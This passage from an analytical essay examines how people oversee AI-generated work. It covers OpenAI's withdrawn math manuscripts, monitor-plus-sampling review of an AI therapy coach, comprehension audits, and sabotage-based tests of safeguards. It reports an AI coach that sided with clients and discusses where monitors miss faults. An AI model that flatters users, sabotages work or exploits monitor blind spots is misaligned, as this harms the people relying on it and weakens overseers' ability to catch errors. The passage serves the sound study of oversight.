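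Eight months later, on 6 October, OpenAI published a much larger body of work, consisting of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems, and each result averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Many had Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could have issues.

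OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct the statements of results.

Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit, as OpenAI did, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Discovery by an internal audit would show that a developer can catch such errors itself, though only after publication.

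By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Infobae cites a report that errors had invalidated the conclusions of some of the corrected manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

By the second day, OpenAI had withdrawn or revised 17 manuscripts, 2.4% of the total. The error rate is unknown because nobody has checked all the others. In Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says he looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. If specialists set most manuscripts aside, errors in them could go unnoticed for a long time.

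A reader may miss these errors because the work is too hard to follow, as with the tangled programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. The errors aren't hidden by polish. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

The manuscripts also undermine the main argument for the visibility view, that checking work takes much less effort than producing it. *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (Bañuelos, 2026) describes how the mathematician Constantin Kogler and a colleague spent ten days working through and rewriting a proof that GPT-6 Astra had found. If 58% of the remaining 719 manuscripts lack a Lean proof of their main result, checking those would take about 5,000 hours, even at the 12 hours each that Leike estimated for reviewing a machine-learning paper. A Lean proof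 makes checking easy again, but only for what its theorem states.

In October, OpenAI announced a later result, a 1,147-page proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but kept the text private. According to Hindustan Times, a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Withholding the text protects other researchers from building on a mistake, but it also means that only a few people can look for one.

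### Sampling and monitoring instead of full review

When there is too much output for people to review properly, an organisation can have software monitor all of it and ask people to examine part of it. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) describe such a system at Grow Therapy, a US company whose AI coach talks with clients between therapy sessions. They apply Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to clinicians who would have to read every conversation.

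One language model monitors each conversation for signs of danger. If it detects a serious risk, the system pauses the conversation and alerts the client's therapist. Another model scores every conversation for quality. Clinicians review safety alerts first. They also review extra samples of long or low-scoring conversations and a random sample of the rest.

Over more than 350,000 conversations, these reviews found at least two recurring faults. The system sent people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, and the company adjusted its safety thresholds in response. The coach also tended to take the client's side in personal conflicts. Sampling can therefore find faults, but these examples don't show that it finds more than full review would. Three of the five researchers also work for the company. A coaching conversation is much easier to read than a codebase, so the method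 may work less well for long technical work.

Targeted review, in which people check only the outputs a monitor flags, catches more faults than reviewing everything in the same time only if the monitor flags enough of the faulty outputs. Suppose reviewers have 100 hours for 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are faulty. If they spend six minutes on each output and catch 20% of the faulty ones, they catch 10. If they instead spend an hour on each of 100 flagged outputs, they might catch 80% of the faulty ones among them. That would be 20 if the monitor flagged 25 faulty outputs, but only four if it did no better than chance and flagged about five. In this example, targeted review catches more only if the 100 flagged outputs include more than a quarter of all the faulty ones.

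Monitors don't always meet that standard, as GPT-5-mini's confidence on questions about deceptive behaviour showed. The random sample matters because reviewers who look only at flagged outputs never learn what the monitor missed.

Random samples reveal common faults but usually miss rare ones. A sample of 300 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of conversations, but only a 3% chance if the fault affects one in 10,000. Reviewers who find a fault have caught only the examples in their sample, so the benefit comes from fixing the cause. Sampling is therefore more useful for recurring faults than for the scattered errors that Hägele and colleagues found in long reasoning.

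People can also test whether reviewers understand a sample of the work, instead of checking a sample of the outputs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for companies that use AI to develop AI. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, development that depended on it would have to stop until they could. Repeated failures would lead to heavier penalties, including withdrawing affected releases.

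Bodkin and colleagues expect people to check more carefully if they might be audited. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. This supports their expectation, although the experiment predates AI agents by decades. The audits also would not test whether the work is correct, so a developer might explain a billing program's design well without having noticed that it ignores refunds.

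Two further proposals, by Chan and colleagues, would measure oversight more directly. In the first, an organisation tells an AI system to sabotage its work, for example by spoiling an experiment, and checks whether the usual safeguards catch it. Because the organisation knows which faults exist, it can calculate the share that were caught, though deliberate sabotage may differ from ordinary mistakes. In the second, the organisation traces each defect it later discovers and records how long the defect went unnoticed and how much human and automated review the work had received. At the software company, such records could have shown whether changes that no person reviewed had more known defects, but they would still leave out defects that nobody had found.
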